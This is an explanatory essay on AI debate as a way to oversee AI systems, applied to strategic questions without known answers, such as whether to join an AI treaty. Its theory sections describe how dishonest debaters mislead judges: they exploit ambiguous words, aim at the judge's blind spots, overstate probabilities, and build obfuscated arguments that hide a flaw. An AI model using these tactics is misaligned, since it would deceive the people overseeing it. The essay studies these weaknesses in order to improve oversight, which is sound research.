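# AI Debate on Strategic Questions That Lack Ground Truth

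## What AI debate is and which strategic questions lack a known answer

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge decides which one won. The verdict sets the debaters' rewards, and the winner gains what the loser loses. The judge is usually a person who knows less about the subject than the debaters, although many experiments use a weaker AI model instead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. They hoped that someone who could not check a long argument alone could still tell who was right after a capable opponent had looked for its weakest point.

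AI debate might improve strategic advice, because two well-informed opponents could expose weak reasoning that a single adviser would leave alone. This would be useful to a minister, who cannot check a forecast of a rival's behaviour the way an engineer checks a calculation. But nearly all of the evidence on debate comes from questions whose answers the researchers already had. When two groups reported encouraging results in 2024, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while many questions outside mathematics do not.

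### How a debate runs

In the original version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and awards the win to the debater who "said the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, propose Alaska and Bali respectively, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bali wins, even though nobody has mentioned beaches, Hawaii or the weather in February. A debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. The result is evidence about the rest of the tree only because a strong opponent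 would have taken a more damaging line if one existed. The scheme therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, arguing for the true answer should win when both sides play as well as they can. This is the honest equilibrium, for which there are proofs under idealised conditions.

In the original format, debaters choose what to argue for, and may argue that the question is too hard to answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true side and the other the false side, to see whether the true side wins. Formats differ in other ways too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The two debaters wrote simultaneously because earlier work suggested that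 judges favour whoever speaks second.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had a more active role. They questioned the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. However, calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer.

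### Training a model, or helping someone decide

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for another.) A single Google model played two roles, solving a mathematics problem as Alice and attacking the solution as Bob. A smaller model, which the researchers never updated, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, for example, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25, and training reinforced the behavior that scored higher. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, users need only the opening answer, so a government could take advice from a debate-trained model without reading a debate.

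The other use of debate does not involve training the model. Two systems argue in front of the person who has to choose, and the debate is useful if that person reaches a better-founded view than they would have by some other method. Most experiments are closer to this use than to training, since the researchers only instruct existing models to argue and then count how often the judge is right.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer randomly chosen to be right or wrong, and the judge questions it. They meant this as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce whatever people rate highly and may learn only to sound truthful. Consultancy is also much like ordinary chatbot use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive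 Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

The resemblance is loose, though, because nobody assigns a chatbot the wrong answer half the time. That probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) conceded about their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested an "open" version in which the consultant picks its own side, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a consultancy baseline that never forces the consultant to argue for a false answer. Beating a randomly assigned consultant does not show that debate would beat a competent, honest adviser, which is what a government would otherwise use.

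Debate and consultancy are both studied in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading method in the field. Researchers often test such methods by "sandwiching", which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed from an earlier proposal. They choose a task on which the model outperforms ordinary people but falls short of experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end.

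Someone therefore has to be able to grade them. This is already hard in an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly, and part of the judgement is subjective.

### A treaty and four kinds of missing answer

Suppose a government must decide whether to join a treaty with a rival power. The treaty limits large AI training runs and allows each side to inspect the other's data centres. The government asks two AI systems to debate the matter, one for joining and one against. Their arguments will lean on at least four claims:

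- Inspectors could detect a violation of a given size, say a training run at ten times the limit.
- The rival will ratify within a year.
- Without the treaty, the rival would have raced faster.
- The added safety is worth the lost lead.

None of these claims has ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the debate. The reasons differ by claim.

The question about inspectors has an answer, but the judge cannot see it. The answer depends on power consumption, chip counts and the number of visits the treaty allows, and engineers could largely settle it by staging a violation in one of their own data centres and sending in a team. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, called such things secrets, which a spy can steal, such as the size of a warhead on a Soviet missile. Most debate experiments also use questions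 whose answers exist but are hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues, for instance, let their debaters read a short story that the judge could not read.

The claim stays this way only while the size of the violation and the inspectors' powers are fixed. Gregory Treverton, another veteran of the National Intelligence Council, gives a cautionary example in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. US intelligence treated the question of Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle with a hidden solution, and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that analysts might have done better to ask whether Saddam had reasons to boast of weapons he lacked. In the treaty debate, "could inspectors detect it?" can likewise become "how hard will the rival try to hide it?", which is a question about future conduct.

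Ratification is a question about future conduct from the start. Nye called such questions mysteries and gave the example "will Yeltsin be in power a year from now?" Stolen documents could not have answered it, because Yeltsin did not know either. No debater can quote a passage that settles such a question, but the answer does eventually become known. A year later Yeltsin was still president, and anyone who had written down a probability could score it. The government, however, must decide before the answer is known. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* reports that, according to expert human forecasters, the main strategic failures of the AI agents in that study were in judging leaders' incentives and how likely leaders were to follow through on stated plans, which is a reason for care with a claim about ratification.

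Whether the rival would have raced faster without the treaty is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Such questions arise in IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, when analysts ask whether better methods would have averted a past failure. If the government joins the treaty, it will never observe what the rival would have done otherwise, however long it waits. The rival's record of compliance can also mislead. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A rival that stays under the limit for five years may have held back because of the treaty, or may never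 have planned a larger run. Since nobody can re-run history, IARPA tested its methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. This gives an answer for the simulated world, but how closely the simulation matches the real one remains open.

Two ministers could agree on everything so far and still disagree about whether the safety is worth the lost lead. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect disagreements about which actions are good to persist even among people with full knowledge and unlimited time to think. Zhang and colleagues restrict their mathematical model to statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes the ministers' question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, do include the choice between two immigration policies among the questions AI systems might debate. Their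 model has a function, τ, that measures how far an answer is from the truth. For the question of which restaurant to visit, τ could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with each one. A country's policy affects many people, so someone has to decide whose dissatisfaction counts before τ has a value.

Irving and Askell suggest that when a question depends on such disagreements, an AI system can often default to inaction and let people deliberate further. This is less reassuring for the treaty, because both sides continue training while the government deliberates.

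A crude calculation shows how the recommendation hangs on all four claims. Assume that the treaty achieves nothing unless the rival ratifies and inspectors can catch a serious violation. Let r be the probability of ratification and d the probability of detection. Let g be the number of percentage points by which a working treaty cuts the risk of disaster, compared with the race that would otherwise have taken place. Let w be the months of lead the government would give up for one point less risk. If joining costs six months of lead whatever happens, the government should join when

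r × d × g × w > 6.

With the invented values r = 0.6, d = 0.8, g = 5 and w = 3, the product is 7.2 and the advice is to join. Changing any one of these numbers as follows reverses the advice. The product falls to 4.5 if detection is 0.5, and to 4.8 if ratification is 0.4. It falls to about 4.3 if g is only 3 because the rival would not have raced so hard anyway, and to 4.8 if the government is willing to trade only two months per point. The real claims would also affect one another, since a rival might refuse to ratify because the inspections would work. Winning the argument about inspections directly settles only d, so a judge who then declares for joining has also taken a position, knowingly or not, on r, g and w.

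### Where a debate would need the truth

A known answer could matter for rewarding the debaters, judging the debate and testing whether the method works. AI debate bases the reward on the judge's verdict, so rewarding the debaters doesn't require a known answer. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge's decision determines the reward, while a separate quantity, the debate error, measures how far the winning answer is from the truth.

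Judges can also do without the answer, but they need something to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that nobody ever reveals, which two debaters can't usefully argue about. The ratification question offers a little more evidence, since a judge could at least look up how the rival's legislature voted on earlier treaties.

Testing debate is harder. Irving and Askell observe that developers with a source of truth would train on it directly, and that without one nobody can measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not.

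## Theory: why honesty should win, and what the proof asks of the judge

When nobody can check a debate's verdict afterwards, the case for trusting it rests on the honest equilibrium, where honesty is the winning strategy. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, a liar should lose to an equally able opponent. But a refutation only helps if the judge can recognise it, so Irving and colleagues have the debaters narrow their disagreement to a question small enough for the judge to answer unaided. That answer is called the leaf judgement.

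### Narrowing a question down

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, but only has time to test whether one number is prime. Alice has to split her total between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. The true counts are four and two, so she must exaggerate somewhere, and she says four and three. Bob challenges the upper count. Alice has to divide her three between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one prime each, so she must exaggerate again. After four splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

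If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to attack. A range of a million numbers needs only about twenty splits, while a judge working alone would have to test every number.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives a way to measure how far this can carry a limited judge. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast algorithm, H. Working alone, H can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one AI system may show it a proposed solution, H can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Adding an opponent extends the range again. Alice now wins if she has some statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, H decides in her favour:

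there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially, rather than explosively, with the length of the question, debate can solve a class of problems called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

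The theorem depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is false. Real debaters have limits, so a debate can contain obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw. The second is that the judge answers correctly at the leaf. A mathematician can ensure this by choosing an H that suits the problem, but a government has to work with the ministers and officials it has. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies only, and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

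*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* later strengthened the guarantee. Following its protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, whereas an earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average. Bob can also win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Suppose she claims that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion. If she says that 66 do and the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if she relies on an argument that fragile. This seems a sensible rule for questions that involve fuzzy human judgement, though a person still has to judge the paper that Bob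 picks.

### How the truth affects the reward

The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict. Two worlds might differ only in whether the rival would have raced faster without the treaty. If the debaters make the same statements in both and the judge answers the final question the same way, the rewards are identical. The truth can therefore affect the reward only by changing what the debaters argue or what the judge sees when answering the final question.

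How much the debaters gain from their knowledge depends on the judge, so that knowledge is not a separate safeguard. Bob steers the prime debate towards 15 because he expects the judge to know that 15 is not prime. If the judge believed that all odd numbers were prime, Bob would gain nothing by raising 15, however well he understood arithmetic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defines the correct answer to a leaf question as the answer the human gives. Its guarantee is therefore that a debate will reach the conclusion implied by the human's small judgements, and those judgements can be wrong.

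A judge may need to read very little to decide a debate correctly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, from the transcript and the original input, to reach the correct decision. In their main protocol, Alice writes out every step of a long computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes about log₂(s) bits for a computation of s steps, and three more bits for Alice's result at that step and the two inputs to it. For an input of n bits, they prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. They estimate around 20 bits for a million-bit input. Choosing at random which bits to inspect hardly reduces this number.

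The result makes human oversight seem to take little work, but it leaves little room for error. Most of the bits the judge reads give an address, and only the last three contain the substance of the dispute. A judge who gets that one step wrong will reverse the verdict, even if the other million steps are sound. If the judge misreads each of 20 bits with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If three people read each bit and take a majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

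Voting does not help with a mistake that all three people share, and debaters have a reason to look for shared mistakes. Irving and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they trained a judge to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, then let two programs argue for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on eights and nines, because it was easy to make this judge misread a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

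*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI agents do research, optimisation will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges are subject to anchoring and hindsight bias. The theorems therefore depend on the judge being right about the particular questions that debaters choose to end on, which is a stronger condition than being right most of the time.

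### A careful judge with limited patience

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can reach the wrong verdict if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey study this in a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Two debaters who know the whole list take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on whatever the debaters reveal. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise them, so they can only choose which features to reveal.

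If the answer depends on no more than N features, telling the truth is the best strategy, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, the debate can go as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose joining the treaty is right only if four separate conditions hold, each with a 50% chance as far as the judge knows. Suppose also that all four hold. With two turns, the debater who favours joining can establish two conditions, while the opponent spends both turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then gives joining a 25% chance of being right, which is closer to the false answer than to the true one. With three turns, the judge reaches 50%. The true answer wins only with four turns. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a more complicated argument than the other.

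They describe two other kinds of difficult question. Some debates are unstable, meaning that the last undisclosed fact could always reverse the answer. In others, a dishonest debater can raise a string of unlikely problems, each with an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater uses up turns answering them. In a debate about inspections, one side could easily keep proposing exotic ways to hide a data centre, which the other would have to answer one at a time until the minister loses patience.

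The model does better when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each debater then leads with the strongest points, the judge adds them up, and the remaining error comes only from evidence that nobody had time to present. Strategic evidence is often not independent. For example, three press reports of a rival's plans count as one piece of evidence if they all come from the same official.

One of the tests Kovařík and Carey suggest does not require a known answer. If reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A government could run this test on any of its questions. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities can reach the wrong answer whichever debater speaks first.

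### The treaty claims at the leaf

Of the four claims in the treaty example, the one about inspectors suits the theory best. The debaters can narrow "could inspectors detect a run ten times over the limit?" to how much electricity such a run would use, then to whether a particular meter would register it, and then to a clause about who may read the meter. The judge can look up the clause, as well as the result of any violation engineers have staged. The main difficulty is combining the answers. Irving and colleagues note that narrowing works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right answer in general. An estimate of 80% for detection would depend on many interacting considerations.

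Debaters can also narrow a question about ratification, but the smaller questions are still forecasts. "Will the rival ratify within a year?" becomes "will the leader submit the treaty?" and then "will the northern faction vote for it?" Arithmetic can't settle that last question the way it settled the prime debate at the number 15, so when the debaters have used up their turns, the judge has to rely on an impression of the northern faction.

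Chance adds a further problem, which Irving and colleagues describe for simulations. If each step determines the next, debaters can find an error by repeatedly halving the sequence. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can pick a sequence in which every step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. Suppose Alice describes ten events leading to ratification, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. A judge who examines any one event will find it likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Bob could reply with an equally plausible story in which ratification fails. But a dishonest debater could make the same reply to a sound forecast. Irving and colleagues leave open which protocol is right for such questions.

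The claim that the rival would have raced faster without the treaty rests partly on smaller claims that a judge can check, such as those about chip orders, construction permits and budgets. The difficult step is inferring what the rival would have done from what it had prepared to do. Large chip orders might show that the rival intended to race, or that it wanted a strong position in the negotiations. A judge who always reads such orders as preparation for a race will reward the debater who cites them, and no later event will correct the habit.

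When the question is whether the added safety is worth the lost lead, the leaf can be the judge's own preference, such as whether they would give up six months of lead to cut the risk of disaster by two percentage points. In one sense this is easier than the counterfactual, since the judge has direct access to the answer. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that people have limited knowledge and various biases about their own values, and expects the quality of their answers to depend on how they are asked. A minister might accept "six months for two points" and reject "letting the rival draw level", although both describe the same bargain. Each debater will try to end on the wording that helps its side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values among the problems still open for their theory.

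### Admitting ignorance

A debater facing one of these harder claims could say that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. On the vacation question, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

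They also describe a case in which a debater can demonstrate ignorance. Two players debate who would win a game of Go, but the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to settle, so Bob plays to win quickly while she plays to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the answer depends on moves beyond the limit.

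Something similar could work for the inspections. Alice might say that no one can estimate the detection rate without a staged test, and Bob could refute her with good evidence from existing facilities. It is harder to see what would refute her on the counterfactual, because "Nobody can know what the rival would have done" is always strictly true. A judge who accepts this claim once may have to accept it every time, and Irving and colleagues recognise that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing is certain. A judge who never accepts such a claim will push the debaters into false confidence. Irving and colleagues add that only one of these failures is easy to notice. People will see if debaters constantly plead ignorance, but they may never find out that Alice should have admitted ignorance and that Bob was unable to show it.

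A government that has to decide anyway will probably want more than "unknown". It could ask the debaters for probabilities, which would distinguish 60% from 95%. Irving and colleagues suggest something close to this for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. Debaters state their confidence in each point, and an opponent may attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

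### Rewarding honest probabilities

Debates about probabilities need a different way of choosing the winner. Barnes and Christiano, who tested debate with human debaters and judges, give an example in *Debate update* in which the honest probability that a claim is true is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose answer turns out closer wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, so a system trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

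Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, with debaters trained to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Under a logarithmic rule, a debater who gives probability p scores log₂(p) if the claim is true and log₂(1 − p) if it is false. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

| | Claim true (98% of cases) | Claim false (2% of cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
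| Honest debater, 98% | −0.029 | −5.644 | −0.141 |
| Dishonest debater, 99.99% | −0.0001 | −13.288 | −0.266 |

The dishonest debater still does slightly better in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two, the penalty for overconfidence is large enough to put the honest debater about 0.12 ahead on average. If each debater's reward is their own score minus the opponent's, the game remains zero-sum and the honest debater still does better on average.

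This works only when somebody eventually learns whether the claim was true. For the ratification claim, the organisers could withhold the reward for a year, which would be slow but possible. Waiting would not help with the counterfactual, because its outcome can never be observed.

An obvious substitute is the judge's opinion at the end of the debate. Barnes and Christiano do not analyse that substitution, but the algebra is short. Let q be the judge's final probability that the claim is true, and score each debater as if the claim were true with probability q. A debater who reports p then receives

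q × log₂(p) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p).

The best report is where the slope with respect to p is zero. This gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and therefore p = q. The debater's own belief does not appear in the calculation. When the judge replaces the known outcome, a rule that would otherwise reward people for stating their real beliefs rewards them for predicting the judge.

Suppose a debater is justifiably 98% sure that the rival would have raced, but expects the judge to end up at 70%. The debater would score about −1.71 by reporting 98% and about −0.88 by reporting 70%. If the debater is unsure where the judge will end up, the best report is the average of the judge's possible final probabilities.

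Kovařík and Carey's model gives a closely related result. It penalises each debater for the distance between their answer and the judge's final belief, and the best answers lie exactly within the range of beliefs that optimal argument can produce. Whether those answers are accurate depends on how well the judge responds to argument.

If good arguments reliably bring the judge to the truth, predicting the judge is the same as predicting the truth, and the debater who is 98% sure should try to bring the judge up to 98%. But without a known outcome to score against, the scoring rule itself doesn't protect honesty. If that debater sees that the judge is stuck at 70%, honestly reporting 98% lowers the debater's score. For problems without ground truth, Barnes and Christiano expect any system of incentives to risk rewarding answers that sound plausible to the people supervising it.

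### Allowing for wrong answers

Even if judges are sometimes wrong, a debate protocol might still be safe as long as no argument depends too heavily on the questions they get wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes such a protocol. It assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but not which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

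A complete list of rejected questions would be too long to write down, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a particular question, and can check that Cliff does not reject too many by testing him on a sample from μ.

Choosing μ is a serious difficulty, as Irving acknowledges. It could be the range of questions that people normally answer, or the range that debates actually end on once the debaters are skilled. These may be very different, because debaters might steer towards questions that people rarely meet and often get wrong.

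For the treaty, suppose that μ covers the questions people normally answer, that half a percent of those concern foreign leaders' private intentions, and that ε is 1%. Bob can reject every question about private intentions, so Alice cannot win with any argument that needs one. She will probably fail to establish that the rival would have raced, and a debater arguing the opposite would fail for the same reason. That result is cautious and perhaps right. Suppose instead that μ covers the questions on which treaty debates end, and that a third of those concern private intentions. Bob can then reject only a small share of them, so more arguments succeed. But the protocol is safe only if people correctly answer 99% of the questions μ covers, and there is little reason to believe they would.

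Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked in reply how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai objected that many of the questions put to the human judge have no ground truth, so no experiment can measure how often the judge's answers are wrong.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. For example, the human judge might be a perfect device for telling whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate might be about one program. Bob could reject every question relevant to that program and stay well within the limit, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her answer without the device.

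Irving offered two ways to set ε but did not address the example of the computer programs. In some cases, he wrote, people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger, more expert team with extra time. Comparing these answers with ordinary ones gives some idea of ε if μ is also known, though he said μ is hard to know. Alternatively, developers could pick a field such as AI safety research, raise ε until debate stopped making progress there, and then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need it for many safety settings.

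Spending more would help answer the question about the inspectors, since staging a violation gives a much better answer than an official's guess. On ratification, a government could compare its judges' past forecasts with the outcomes, though the next treaty may differ from earlier ones. On the counterfactual, a larger team might find something a hurried judge had missed, but the team could share the judge's mistaken picture of the rival, which would make ε look smaller than it is. The remaining option is to set ε by usefulness. For treaty advice, a government would then choose roughly the largest ε that still let debates produce recommendations, but its judges' real error rate could be higher.

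## Theory: arguments whose flaws neither side can find

A judge can answer every small question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the debate never gets to the question that matters. This can happen when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main reason a debate might give a different result from a full examination of the argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as an area of active research.

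### Physics questions with human debaters

The problem emerged from experiments at OpenAI in which people played the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early rounds in late 2019, which used short, tricky questions from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, but it is easy to think the bubble matters. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

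Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. When the researchers then made debaters split their arguments into short claims and pursue one at a time, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about icebergs, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and a debater would use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

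Cross-examination dealt with much of this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning turned out to be convenient. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that an honest opponent couldn't find, even when the opponent knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The researchers found no rule that fixed this problem.

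The evidence for this is informal. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had written and reviewed some of these arguments, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. No one had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to hide a flaw

The recipe starts with an answer that the debater must defend, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer. The debater then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on both assertions.

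Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and that A is a statement neither debater can settle. Alice argues for F from two premises:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one premise is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob knows Alice has made a mistake, but he can't say which premise is false without settling A. Alice can split each premise again with a new unsettled statement, and exactly one of the four resulting premises will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 premises, and only one is false. A debate that follows a single path through them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending on the false one. A judge who checked premises at random would need to check 973 for a 95% chance of finding it.

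A more concrete example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater can present the test along with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none from X up to the number itself, so it must be prime. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. An honest debater who can't tell can only say that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater says the same about the honest proof.

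Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, because a judge could see that checking the proof is much easier than searching for factors. They worried more about the physics arguments, which gave judges no such clue.

### What the judge sees

The judge hears the same two claims whether the long argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says that mistakes are unlikely enough for the argument to be trustworthy, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake but can't point to one. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct even if it is obfuscated. The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent could find a mistake if there were one. But the honest debater may not know that, or may know it only from an intuition about the subject that is hard to explain.

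If a judge refuses to trust any argument that might hide a flaw, many honest arguments will fail too. Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the most detailed level, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

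Over a long argument, a difference of a few percentage points in how likely each step is to be right has a large effect. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 96% per step, it is about 29%. With 60 steps, the figures are 55% and 9%. So a judge who can't distinguish 99% from 96% on a single step can't tell whether a 30-step conclusion is probably right.

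### Two kinds of knowledge

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people know things in broadly two ways. They can reason step by step, as in logic or computation, or learn from data, as when someone who has seen many cases recognises a pattern. Debate is designed to check the first kind of knowledge. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident because of the second kind, yet unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify. If the debate requires such an argument anyway, the expert has to construct one that differs from their real reasons, and may be no better than the opponent at spotting its errors.

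Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who prefers to solve physics problems by looking at energy instead of forces, because that has worked better in the past. In principle the debater could claim that the method did well on the first half of past problems and on the second half, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim, but neither debater would remember the problems in enough detail. The OpenAI team avoided questions like this. The team had trouble with one about the odd behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed clearly what happens but none of them could find a compelling explanation of why.

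Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for many important decisions, every available argument is too large to search for flaws and too fragile to survive a few. They suggested either finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or finding some way to trust the patterns a model has learned. One idea for the second is imitative generalisation, in which people judge whether a written set of rules is plausible and how well it fits known cases, and then use it on new ones. Barnes told Filan that the team had no version that seemed likely to work.

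Strategic judgement draws on both kinds of knowledge. In the treaty example, the claim about inspectors depends largely on reasoning about electricity, chips and access, while the claims about ratification and the race depend much more on experience of how governments behave. A veteran diplomat might expect the rival's leader to sign the treaty and then stall, having seen other leaders do it.

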